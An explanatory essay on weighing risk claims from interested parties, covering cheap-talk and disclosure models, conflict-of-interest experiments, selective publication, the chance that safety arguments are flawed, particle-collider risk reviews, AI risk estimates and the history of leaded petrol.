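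A company's warning can also be weaker evidence than an expert's. The ordinary company gives a fair number of false warnings, so its warning raises the estimated risk only to 18%, while the expert's raises it to 44%. A statement against interest is very strong evidence only if the speaker would almost never make it when it was false.

Stock analysts' banks often wanted business from the companies the analysts rated, and a "sell" rating could lose them that business. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation, reports that analysts issued about six "buy" ratings for every "sell" in the early 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it "buy" or "strong buy". An investor who knew how rare "sell" ratings were would have learned little from those 11 ratings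 but a good deal from a single "sell".

A gloomy statement may only appear to go against the speaker's interest. A firm may warn about the dangers of its whole industry because it expects new rules to hurt smaller rivals more, or call its product frighteningly powerful because buyers want power. Small admissions can also benefit the speaker. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings became more credible, at least in the short term. Whether a statement really goes against interest depends on what the speaker expects to lose if people believe it.

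### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Real speakers can say more than "safe" or "dangerous", and they often give exact figures. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener can't check. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In that model, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's reveals only a range in which the truth lies, even when the speaker knows it exactly.

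A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case in which the speaker wants the listener to aim too high. A speaker biased towards low risk is the mirror image of that case. Suppose the risk $t$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Only the speaker knows $t$, and the listener must choose a level of precaution $y$. The listener would like $y$ to equal $t$ and has a loss of $(y-t)^2$, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The speaker would like $y$ to be lower than $t$ by an amount $b$, the speaker's bias, and has a loss of $(y-(t-b))^2$. The listener knows $b$.

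Suppose $b$ is 0.1. If the listener believed any figure the speaker gave, the speaker would report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5. The listener would expect this and add 0.1 back. The speaker would then have a reason to subtract more, so the listener can't rely on exact figures.

A rough statement can. Suppose the speaker says only whether the risk is below or above some cut-off $c$. On hearing "below", the listener chooses the middle of the lower range, $c/2$, and on hearing "above", the middle of the upper range, $(1+c)/2$. The speaker will be truthful on both sides of the cut-off only if, when the risk is exactly $c$, the two responses are equally attractive. The speaker's preferred precaution, $c-b$, must then lie halfway between them:

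$$c-b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad c=\frac{1}{2}+2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. The listener responds to "below 0.7" with a precaution of 0.35 and to "above 0.7" with 0.85. A speaker who knows that the risk is 0.75 wants a precaution of 0.65. That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the speaker gives an honest warning, even though nobody would punish a lie. A cut-off of 0.5 would fail, because a speaker who knew the risk was 0.55 would do better by saying "below 0.5".

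At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off reaches 1, the upper range disappears, and nothing the speaker says is credible. Smaller biases allow more precise statements. Three ranges are possible when the bias is below 1/12, and at a bias of 0.05 the boundaries between them are at about 0.53 and 0.87. A listener facing a bias of 0.1 should therefore take "the risk is 0.02" to mean only "the risk is below 0.7".

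Even so, the two-range statement cuts the listener's expected loss by about 63% compared with hearing nothing. The warning raises the listener's estimate from 0.5 to 0.85, while the reassurance lowers it only to 0.35. The reassurance is vaguer because it covers all the cases in which the speaker would be tempted to give it.

All this depends on the speaker wanting more precaution when the risk is higher. Bearing some of the downside is one thing that can make a speaker want this, which is a further reason to care how much of the harm they would bear. Reassurance from someone who wants no precaution at any level of risk is worthless as evidence, because they would offer it however high the risk was. An employer likewise learns nothing by asking job applicants whether they are good workers, since every applicant says yes.

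The model also always has a second solution, called babbling, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Complete distrust can sustain itself this way. If the public would ignore a company's warnings as readily as its reassurances, the company gains nothing by giving an honest warning.

### When silence is bad news

Some claims can be checked. A company that has to produce the laboratory's report can't easily lie about a test result, but it can withhold the report. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a listener should take such silence as bad news.

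Suppose inspectors give every restaurant in a city a hygiene score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common. A restaurant can post its score or hide it, but can't forge it. If customers assumed that restaurants without a posted score were average, every restaurant scoring above 50 would post. The rest would average 25, so once customers realized this, those above 25 would post too. This would continue until only the worst restaurants had nothing to gain by posting, and customers could assume that any hidden score was near zero.

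The same suspicion applies to what a speaker leaves out of a partial answer. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. If he could just as easily have shown the repair records, the buyer should wonder why he didn't.

The argument holds only if listeners know that the speaker has information to withhold. Suppose half the restaurants have never been inspected and can't prove that they haven't. Inspected restaurants that scored below about 41 can then stay silent and pass as uninspected, and customers should estimate a silent restaurant's score at about 41, not zero. Silence is still mildly bad news. A company that has never tested for a hazard benefits from the same doubt, and so has a reason not to test.

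Silence can also have innocent causes. Publishing may be expensive or reveal a trade secret. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be safest for a speaker who doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. They also cite a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. And where courts punish companies for withholding bad news, silence can be reassuring.

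Listeners may not realize that silence can hide bad news. In the laboratory games reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), people were not suspicious enough when others disclosed nothing, and players with poor results took advantage by withholding them.

### Signals that cost something

A speaker who can't prove a claim may still be able to back it with a costly signal, an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't believe the claim. The MIT lecture uses the example of a degree, which can show ability to an employer if it is easier for able students to get.

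Suppose a company would gain $3 million from convincing a town that its plant is safe, and it offers to forfeit a $50 million bond if there is an accident. The offer makes sense if the company puts the risk at 1%, because the bond's expected cost is then $500,000, but not if it puts the risk at 20%, which raises the expected cost to $10 million. The town can conclude that the company puts the risk below 6%, where the expected cost equals the gain. Spending $3 million on advertisements would be much weaker evidence, because advertisements cost the same whether or not the plant is safe.

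*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between cheap talk and proof, in which speakers can lie but face a penalty for it. Damage to their reputation and the threat of a fraud case can both act as that penalty.

A bond shows only what the company believes, and like liability and insurance, it is no use against human extinction. A credible signal about that risk has to expose the speaker to a loss before any disaster happens. Letting hostile inspectors in is one possibility, since it does the company little harm if they find nothing and a great deal if they find a problem. A scientist who gives up a well-paid job to warn about a product has likewise shown that she means it, though she may still be wrong.

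### How people discount in practice

The calculations so far assume that listeners know a speaker's interests and correct for them properly. Many conflict-of-interest rules require the speaker to disclose the conflict but leave listeners to correct for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Listeners saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. Listeners always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the listener guessed accurately, while others earned more when the listener guessed too high. In one of the groups where advisers had this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion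 told the listener about it.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict led advisers to inflate their suggestions by about $7 over their private estimates, compared with about $3 when the conflict stayed hidden. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to mark the advice down, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Compared with when the adviser had no conflict, listeners did mark the advice down by about $4 more, but the suggestions were almost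 $8 higher.

People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed their guesses towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the typical error still grew because the guesses were widely scattered.

A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided much of this problem by using house prices. It paired 261 people as advisers and listeners for four rounds, with detailed information on four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. When their conflict of interest was hidden, advisers suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates. When they had to disclose it by hand, the gap was about $52,000. Listeners discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but again by only about half of what they needed to, and they earned over a third less than listeners who didn't know about the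 conflict. Learning the true prices in the later rounds didn't noticeably help.

People can't easily ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer in that direction. The warnings made no significant difference. A confident "zero" or "99%" could similarly pull a listener's estimate toward it, even if the listener considers it worthless. Writing down one's own estimate before hearing anyone else's is an easy precaution.

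Later experiments disagree about how often disclosure backfires. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found further support for both explanations of the advisers' behaviour. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that other experiments have found benefits, but argues that many of them made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain has an intellectual stake in the original result, but the objection seems a good one, since most biased advisers outside a laboratory believe what they say.

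Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Deck and Tracy's review covers a Massachusetts disclosure law that reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law on drug companies' payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment but concentrated the money among fewer doctors.

Doctors are an interesting test because they are trained to judge evidence. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in the funder they named: a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a government agency), or no outside funder. The doctors recognised the better trials. But at any given level of rigour, they trusted a trial less if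 a drug company had paid for it, and the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half those for an NIH-funded trial.

Two later trials found no such discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners were each shown one of 75 real summaries of industry-funded trials. Their average confidence in the conclusions, from 0 to 10, was 3.6 with no disclosure, 3.8 when the summary named the funder, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' conflicts. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding didn't change how credible they found a study, even though they were critical of the industry.

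The studies' designs may explain the difference. The American doctors knew that the study was about funding, and each read three summaries with different funders, so they could compare. The French doctors each read one summary and didn't know what the researchers were testing. If this is the reason, people give less weight to an interested party's word when something prompts them to think about the interest, but otherwise often forget to.

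Commentators disagreed about whether the American doctors were right to discount. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the journal that published the study, argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in its full report. A physician replied in NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) that no report can show every choice behind a trial, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or never publishing a failure. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that these hidden choices could justify a discount, but says a list of scandals doesn't establish how large that discount should be, or that publicly funded researchers are free of similar pressures.

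## When an argument can be judged apart from the person who makes it

Drazen's advice to judge a drug trial by its report, whoever paid for it, follows an old rule against answering an argument by attacking the person who made it. Logic textbooks call this mistake *ad hominem*, Latin for "to the person". In the circumstantial version, a critic rejects a claim because it suits the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the law. The studies serve the owners' interests but may still be sound. The related genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is not a good reason to accept or reject the ring structure.

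On this view, discounting what people say because of their interests looks like a fallacy, even when the discount is calculated. People who warn about AI make this objection too. Some readers suspect that AI executives talk about extinction to impress investors. According to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the danger is equally real or unreal whether or not talking about it is profitable, though the executives' motives do show a little about how far to trust them.

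Both points are right because they concern different things. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that someone who doubts a claim that rests only on a person's word is responding to a statement, not an argument. If a chief executive says only that the risk is zero, he or she has given no argument, so doubting the claim because of who made it does not unfairly dismiss one.

In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) offers a way to tell fair personal attacks from unfair ones. He gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child replies, "You smoke yourself." Walton is discussing people whose conduct contradicts their words, but two of his questions apply equally to self-interest. Does the argument depend on the speaker's credibility? And does the critic conclude only that the speaker's credibility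 is in doubt, or that the claim is false? The child has some reason to doubt that the parent is sincere, but none to think that smoking is safe. If the parent produces pictures of diseased lungs, her sincerity no longer matters. A lawyer who questions a witness's honesty has a stronger case than the child, because testimony depends on honesty.

By these tests, Huang's interest in selling chips is a fair reason to give his unsupported claims little weight, but it would not be a fair reason to refuse to read a proof he wrote.

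### What the listener can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book, had explained why a proof differs from a person's word in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Experts tend to believe true things because there are good arguments for them, and experts have heard the arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. But once a listener has examined the arguments, the belief adds nothing:

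$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{argument})$$

He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, but someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not it is night. In probability terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. A complete argument screens off the speaker's motives in the same way, because a motive can affect which arguments people make but can't make a valid proof invalid.

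Few arguments are complete, however. If a convicted fraudster says that 8,633 isn't prime because it equals 89 × 97, nobody needs to trust him. If he says, correctly, that 8,629 is prime because he tried every possible divisor and none worked, his listeners must either trust his search or repeat it, which takes 24 divisions. Most reassurance is like the second claim, in that somebody looked for a danger and didn't find one. A warning can be easier to check, as when an inspector points to a crack in a dam, but nobody can inspect a machine that doesn't exist yet.

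| What the speaker offers | What the listener can check | What the listener must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Every step, given the skill to follow it | Almost nothing |
| A published study | The method and the reported figures | That the data are real and that no other results are missing |
| A summary of private tests | Whether the summary is consistent | Nearly everything |
| An expert's judgement | The expert's past record | The experience behind the judgement |
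| "We looked and found no danger" | Whatever the listener can search too | How hard the speaker looked |

Yudkowsky accepts that listeners can never ignore authority completely. A good expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps are hard to judge without thirty years of experience. The first commenter on his post objected that complete technical cases are rare, and that people often present only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually defer too much when they could check at least some of the argument themselves. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a person checking them alone would do even worse than one choosing whom to trust. In 2024, another commenter worried about the opposite mistake, because popular cranks often beat experts in front of audiences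 who wrongly think they can follow the argument.

A speaker's motives matter when an argument is incomplete, because they can influence what the speaker leaves out. They can also help a busy listener decide which arguments to check most closely. But they can't count against an argument the listener has already checked in full.

### How true evidence can mislead

Suppose a firm sells a food additive and pays for 20 independent studies of it. Each study has a 50% chance of finding harm if the additive is harmful, and a 5% chance of finding harm by accident if it is harmless. Ten studies find harm, but the firm publishes only the ten that don't.

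A study that finds nothing has a probability of 95% if the additive is harmless and 50% if it is harmful, so it favours safety by 1.9 to 1. The ten published studies together favour safety by

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 600 \text{ to } 1$$

A reader who started with a 10% suspicion of harm would now put the chance at about 1 in 5,500. But each unpublished study favours harm by 10 to 1, and the full set of twenty favours harm by

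$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^{10} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{10} \approx 16 \text{ million to } 1$$

The ten published papers may be entirely true, and a reader could check every calculation without finding a mistake. But they are selected evidence, meaning someone chose true results that support one side and left out the rest. The reader goes wrong by treating the ten results as the only ones.

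Readers could interpret the firm's ten null results much better if they knew how many studies it had started. If they knew it had run twenty and published every null result, they could work out that the other ten were not null. If they knew only that the firm would keep paying for studies until it had ten null results, they should learn nothing from those results, because the firm would get them whether or not the additive was harmful. The number of studies would still be informative, since the firm would need about eleven if the additive was harmless and about twenty if it was harmful. This is the case for public registries in which researchers list each study before they begin it.

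Campaigners can select evidence too. If scientists run 200 such studies of a harmless additive, about ten will find harm by chance. A pressure group that circulates only those ten will seem to have evidence favouring a ban by 10 billion to 1.

As that example shows, a group can mislead people with studies it didn't run. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this tactic, prompted by the tobacco industry's research programme. In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. They share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers run no experiments. They start out doubting the new treatment and learn about it from some of the scientists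 and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that happen to favour the old treatment. Although nobody fakes or suppresses any results, under many settings the scientists all became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

The tactic works because small studies often give misleading results. A treatment that works 55% of the time will fail more often than it succeeds in about 26% of studies with ten patients, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. The propagandist did worse when studies were large, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when policymakers heard from more of the scientists. Adding more scientists didn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listened to the same number, the extra studies often just gave the propagandist more misleading results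 to pass on.

Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient ones. The propagandist's best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. At the extreme, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, so that the new treatment would seem never to work. Even a well-meaning journalist who reported one study from each side in every round made the policymakers slower to reach the truth, though they eventually did.

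These policymakers are rational only in a limited sense, because they apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result but never account for someone having chosen it. They also count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist, although the general pattern remained when the modellers removed this double counting. A listener who suspected selection could do better, for instance by checking whether one source's results differ from everyone else's. So the model shows that selection can mislead people who weigh evidence carefully but overlook how it was selected, as many real readers of research probably do.

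Weatherall and colleagues describe a model that Bruner published with Bennett Holman in 2017, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. None of the researchers changes a method or an opinion, but those with funding publish more and train more students, so their methods spread. Holman and Bruner's example is a class of heart drugs. Industry-funded studies measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and found them highly successful. Later studies counted deaths and found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. Asking whether the money had corrupted the industry-funded researchers would miss the problem, because they would have reached the same conclusions without it.

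Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies already influence research in these ways. One of their examples concerns the statistical standards that worried Douglas. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they set the threshold for significance at 10% instead of the usual 5%. A collaboration studying Meta's effect on the 2020 election found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The p-value was 1.5%, well below the usual threshold, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 7.6%, and the researchers reported no significant effect. Such corrections are good practice, so the stricter test isn't suspicious in itself. But the corrected result would still have been significant at the 10% threshold used in the well-being research.

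Bak-Coleman and colleagues also discuss a study in which Facebook employees reported that an intervention had reduced hate speech. They know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed. They suspect that the company had tried other interventions first, but only the company could confirm or refute this.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if nobody has left anything out, an argument may contain a mistake that no one has noticed. This limits how small a risk any argument can establish, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let $s$ be the risk if the argument is sound, $u$ the risk if it is flawed, and $f$ the chance that it is flawed. The full risk is then

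$$(1-f)\,s + f\,u$$

Suppose that the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

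Such arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored what one form of lithium would contribute, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

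No argument can completely exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil will end the world, which again raises the worry that this reasoning would block everything. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. They also apply the reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the estimate rises to about one in ten million.

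Adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first lowers the limit. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. An interested party can supply such arguments as well as anyone else, as long as the arguments really are independent and outsiders can check them.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

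Physicists have had to make arguments of this kind about their own experiments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert every nucleus it absorbed until it consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. They had a professional interest in the experiment going ahead, but if they were wrong they would die with everyone else.

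Both groups gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets couldn't form. Cosmic rays have also been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Both groups used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. One found that the chance of a fast catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was less than one in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

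In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent found several problems with the groups' reasoning. One group had put the risk of a catastrophe from RHIC at no more than one in 50 million over ten years. Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The group had also said that its limit made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but a risk at that limit adds up to one expected catastrophe over that time.

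The other group's first draft was worse. On its most cautious assumptions the limit was about one in 10,000, and the draft said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the group had been reassured by considering what would have happened to the Moon if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth. In that case, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime, and it would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a one in 10,000 chance of disaster.

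After Kent's criticisms, the group removed its reassuring comments and said that it wasn't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It still regarded the theoretical arguments as sufficient, and Kent didn't dispute them. He complained that the government had authorised the experiment partly based on the first draft, and that as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought approval again. In 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

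These physicists shared the whole downside but still called a one in 10,000 limit comfortable. Kent's account doesn't settle whether their interest in the experiment made them less careful or they were simply confused. He didn't need to know, because he could find the mistakes by reading the papers. CERN, the European laboratory, helped pay for his criticism, though it had an interest in the question because it was planning similar collisions.

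In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but correcting it did not overturn the conclusion.

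CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. The main safety paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gave three arguments that they would not be dangerous. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate and couldn't quickly lose their electric charge, as known physics suggests, natural collisions would already have shown them to be harmless. Third, if they could quickly lose their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

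Ord and colleagues praise this structure but still think the case is incomplete. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC, and the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. There are some reasons to think the chance is lower, since a disaster would require several speculative things to be true at once, and the flaw in the RHIC case turned out not to matter. At one in a million, the expected deaths would fall below one. Whether the risk is acceptable depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which no one knows how to estimate.

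Kent suggested a much stricter limit, of about one in a million billion per year, to match how Britain regulates radioactive waste. An argument with a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed could meet this limit only if the yearly risk, if it was flawed, were below one in 100 billion. Kent recognised that people might call his standard impossibly strict, and that the benefits of research might justify some risk. More practically, he proposed agreeing on an acceptable risk long before an experiment, and including experts with no stake in the experiment.

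A risk estimate far smaller than the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it is not credible, whoever offers it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster, though physicists have never published an estimate. A 1959 interview gives a partial answer to Rudner's question about the first atomic bomb. The interviewer reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the original analysis. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through a colleague that Compton had invented it, and said that it was far too large.

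### Confident predictions of doom

The same limit applies to arguments that a disaster is almost certain. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes it 99.9% likely that AI will kill everyone. If the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall risk is about 82%. A forecaster would have to be about 99% sure that the argument was sound to put the overall risk at 99%. It is hard to be that sure of a long argument about machines nobody has built. Five independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right have only a 59% chance of all being right, though a disaster might still happen by some other route.

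Counter-evidence that a reader has not seen can also make an argument hard to judge. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early and mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very confident in a "fast take-off", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, because the arguments for it had significant gaps and their supporters had not yet dealt with many possible replies. When other writers later published some of those replies, a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slower take-off. Ord and colleagues also warn that someone who builds a model while hoping for a particular answer tends to get it. Their examples include both a protester who expects danger and an advocate who expects safety.

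The same correction has different practical effects on the two sides. Lowering an estimate from 99.9% to 82% rarely changes what anyone should do, because 82% is still far above most people's risk threshold, but raising an estimate from zero can change a great deal. Suppose a critic gives the argument for doom a 1% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if it isn't. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, slightly more than the town would accept from its chemical plant. To get the overall risk below one in a million, the critic would have to give the argument less than a one in a million chance of being sound.

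*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that estimates of AI risk have to come from expert judgement, as risk estimates in other fields often do, and that the probabilities people have given for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Someone who thinks those experts are wrong may well be right, and has good reason to lower the estimate. But lowering it to Huang's zero would require an argument that had no chance of being mistaken.

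## Leaded petrol and the demand for proof of harm

In December 1922 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont whether a new petrol additive might harm the public. Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors had found the additive, replied that he expected the average street to be so free of lead that nobody could detect it, but conceded that "no actual experimental data has been taken". *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, reconstructs the dispute that followed, partly from private letters in which several experts contradicted their public statements.

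The additive, tetraethyl lead, stopped engine knock, which happens when some of the fuel explodes on its own instead of burning smoothly. Midgley's team discovered this on December 9, 1921, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). A few grams, costing about a penny, treated a gallon of petrol. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. If he was wrong about lead in the streets, the people who breathed the exhaust would be harmed, and few of them could trace an illness to the petrol and sue.

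William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the Public Health Service two months before Midgley's letter. Clark wrote that making the additive had already caused several serious cases of lead poisoning, and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the official who would have run them objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry's data instead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Nobody could have known then that the exhaust would harm the public, but anyone who read Midgley's letter could see that he had no measurements to support his reassurance. A year's delay would have been a small loss compared with spreading a lasting poison through every city.

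### Five deaths and a demonstration

GM agreed in 1923 to pay for a US Bureau of Mines study of exhaust from leaded petrol, on condition that the bureau gave the press no progress reports. But in July 1924 GM's own director of research told the American Medical Association that the study would show no danger from exhaust. By August the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive for GM and its partners, had asked for the right to approve anything the bureau published, and the bureau agreed.

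Then, in late October, workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of the 49 workers, five died within days and 35 others fell seriously ill. A supervisor suggested they had gone insane from overwork. The father of one of the dead men said the plant's doctors had told his son the work wouldn't hurt him.

On October 30 Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. He said he would be taking no chance even if he did this every day. A year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. He blamed the workers' injuries on their failure to follow instructions. He separately told the New York *World* that any man who spilled the fluid on himself lost his job.

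Midgley exposed himself to the danger, and he was still wrong about it. His hand-washing demonstration was weak evidence because one brief exposure might well have done him no visible harm even if the fluid was very dangerous. Lead does much of its damage by building up in the body. The public also faced a different risk from his, since people near busy roads would breathe small amounts for years, starting in infancy. Someone who takes a risk shows at most that they think it is small. The rule about spills was a better guide to the danger than Midgley's demonstration.

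The Bureau of Mines published its reassuring findings the next day. Ethyl's veto meant the public might never have heard about a worrying result, but it didn't by itself make the findings wrong. The design of the experiment was a bigger problem. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept its animals' cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust build up. An experiment like that would probably find no harm even if the dust on real streets was dangerous.

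### What the experts said in 1925

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol after the deaths. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming called a conference in Washington. The makers treated the deaths as a problem of factory discipline. Hamilton replied that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control them across the whole country. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused to study the additive on GM's terms, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

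Hamilton and Henderson had no data on the public either. They reasoned from what lead had done to workers in other industries. Henderson had also told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue might cause mania in people along the street. The slow poisoning he described at the conference was a much more accurate picture of the danger.

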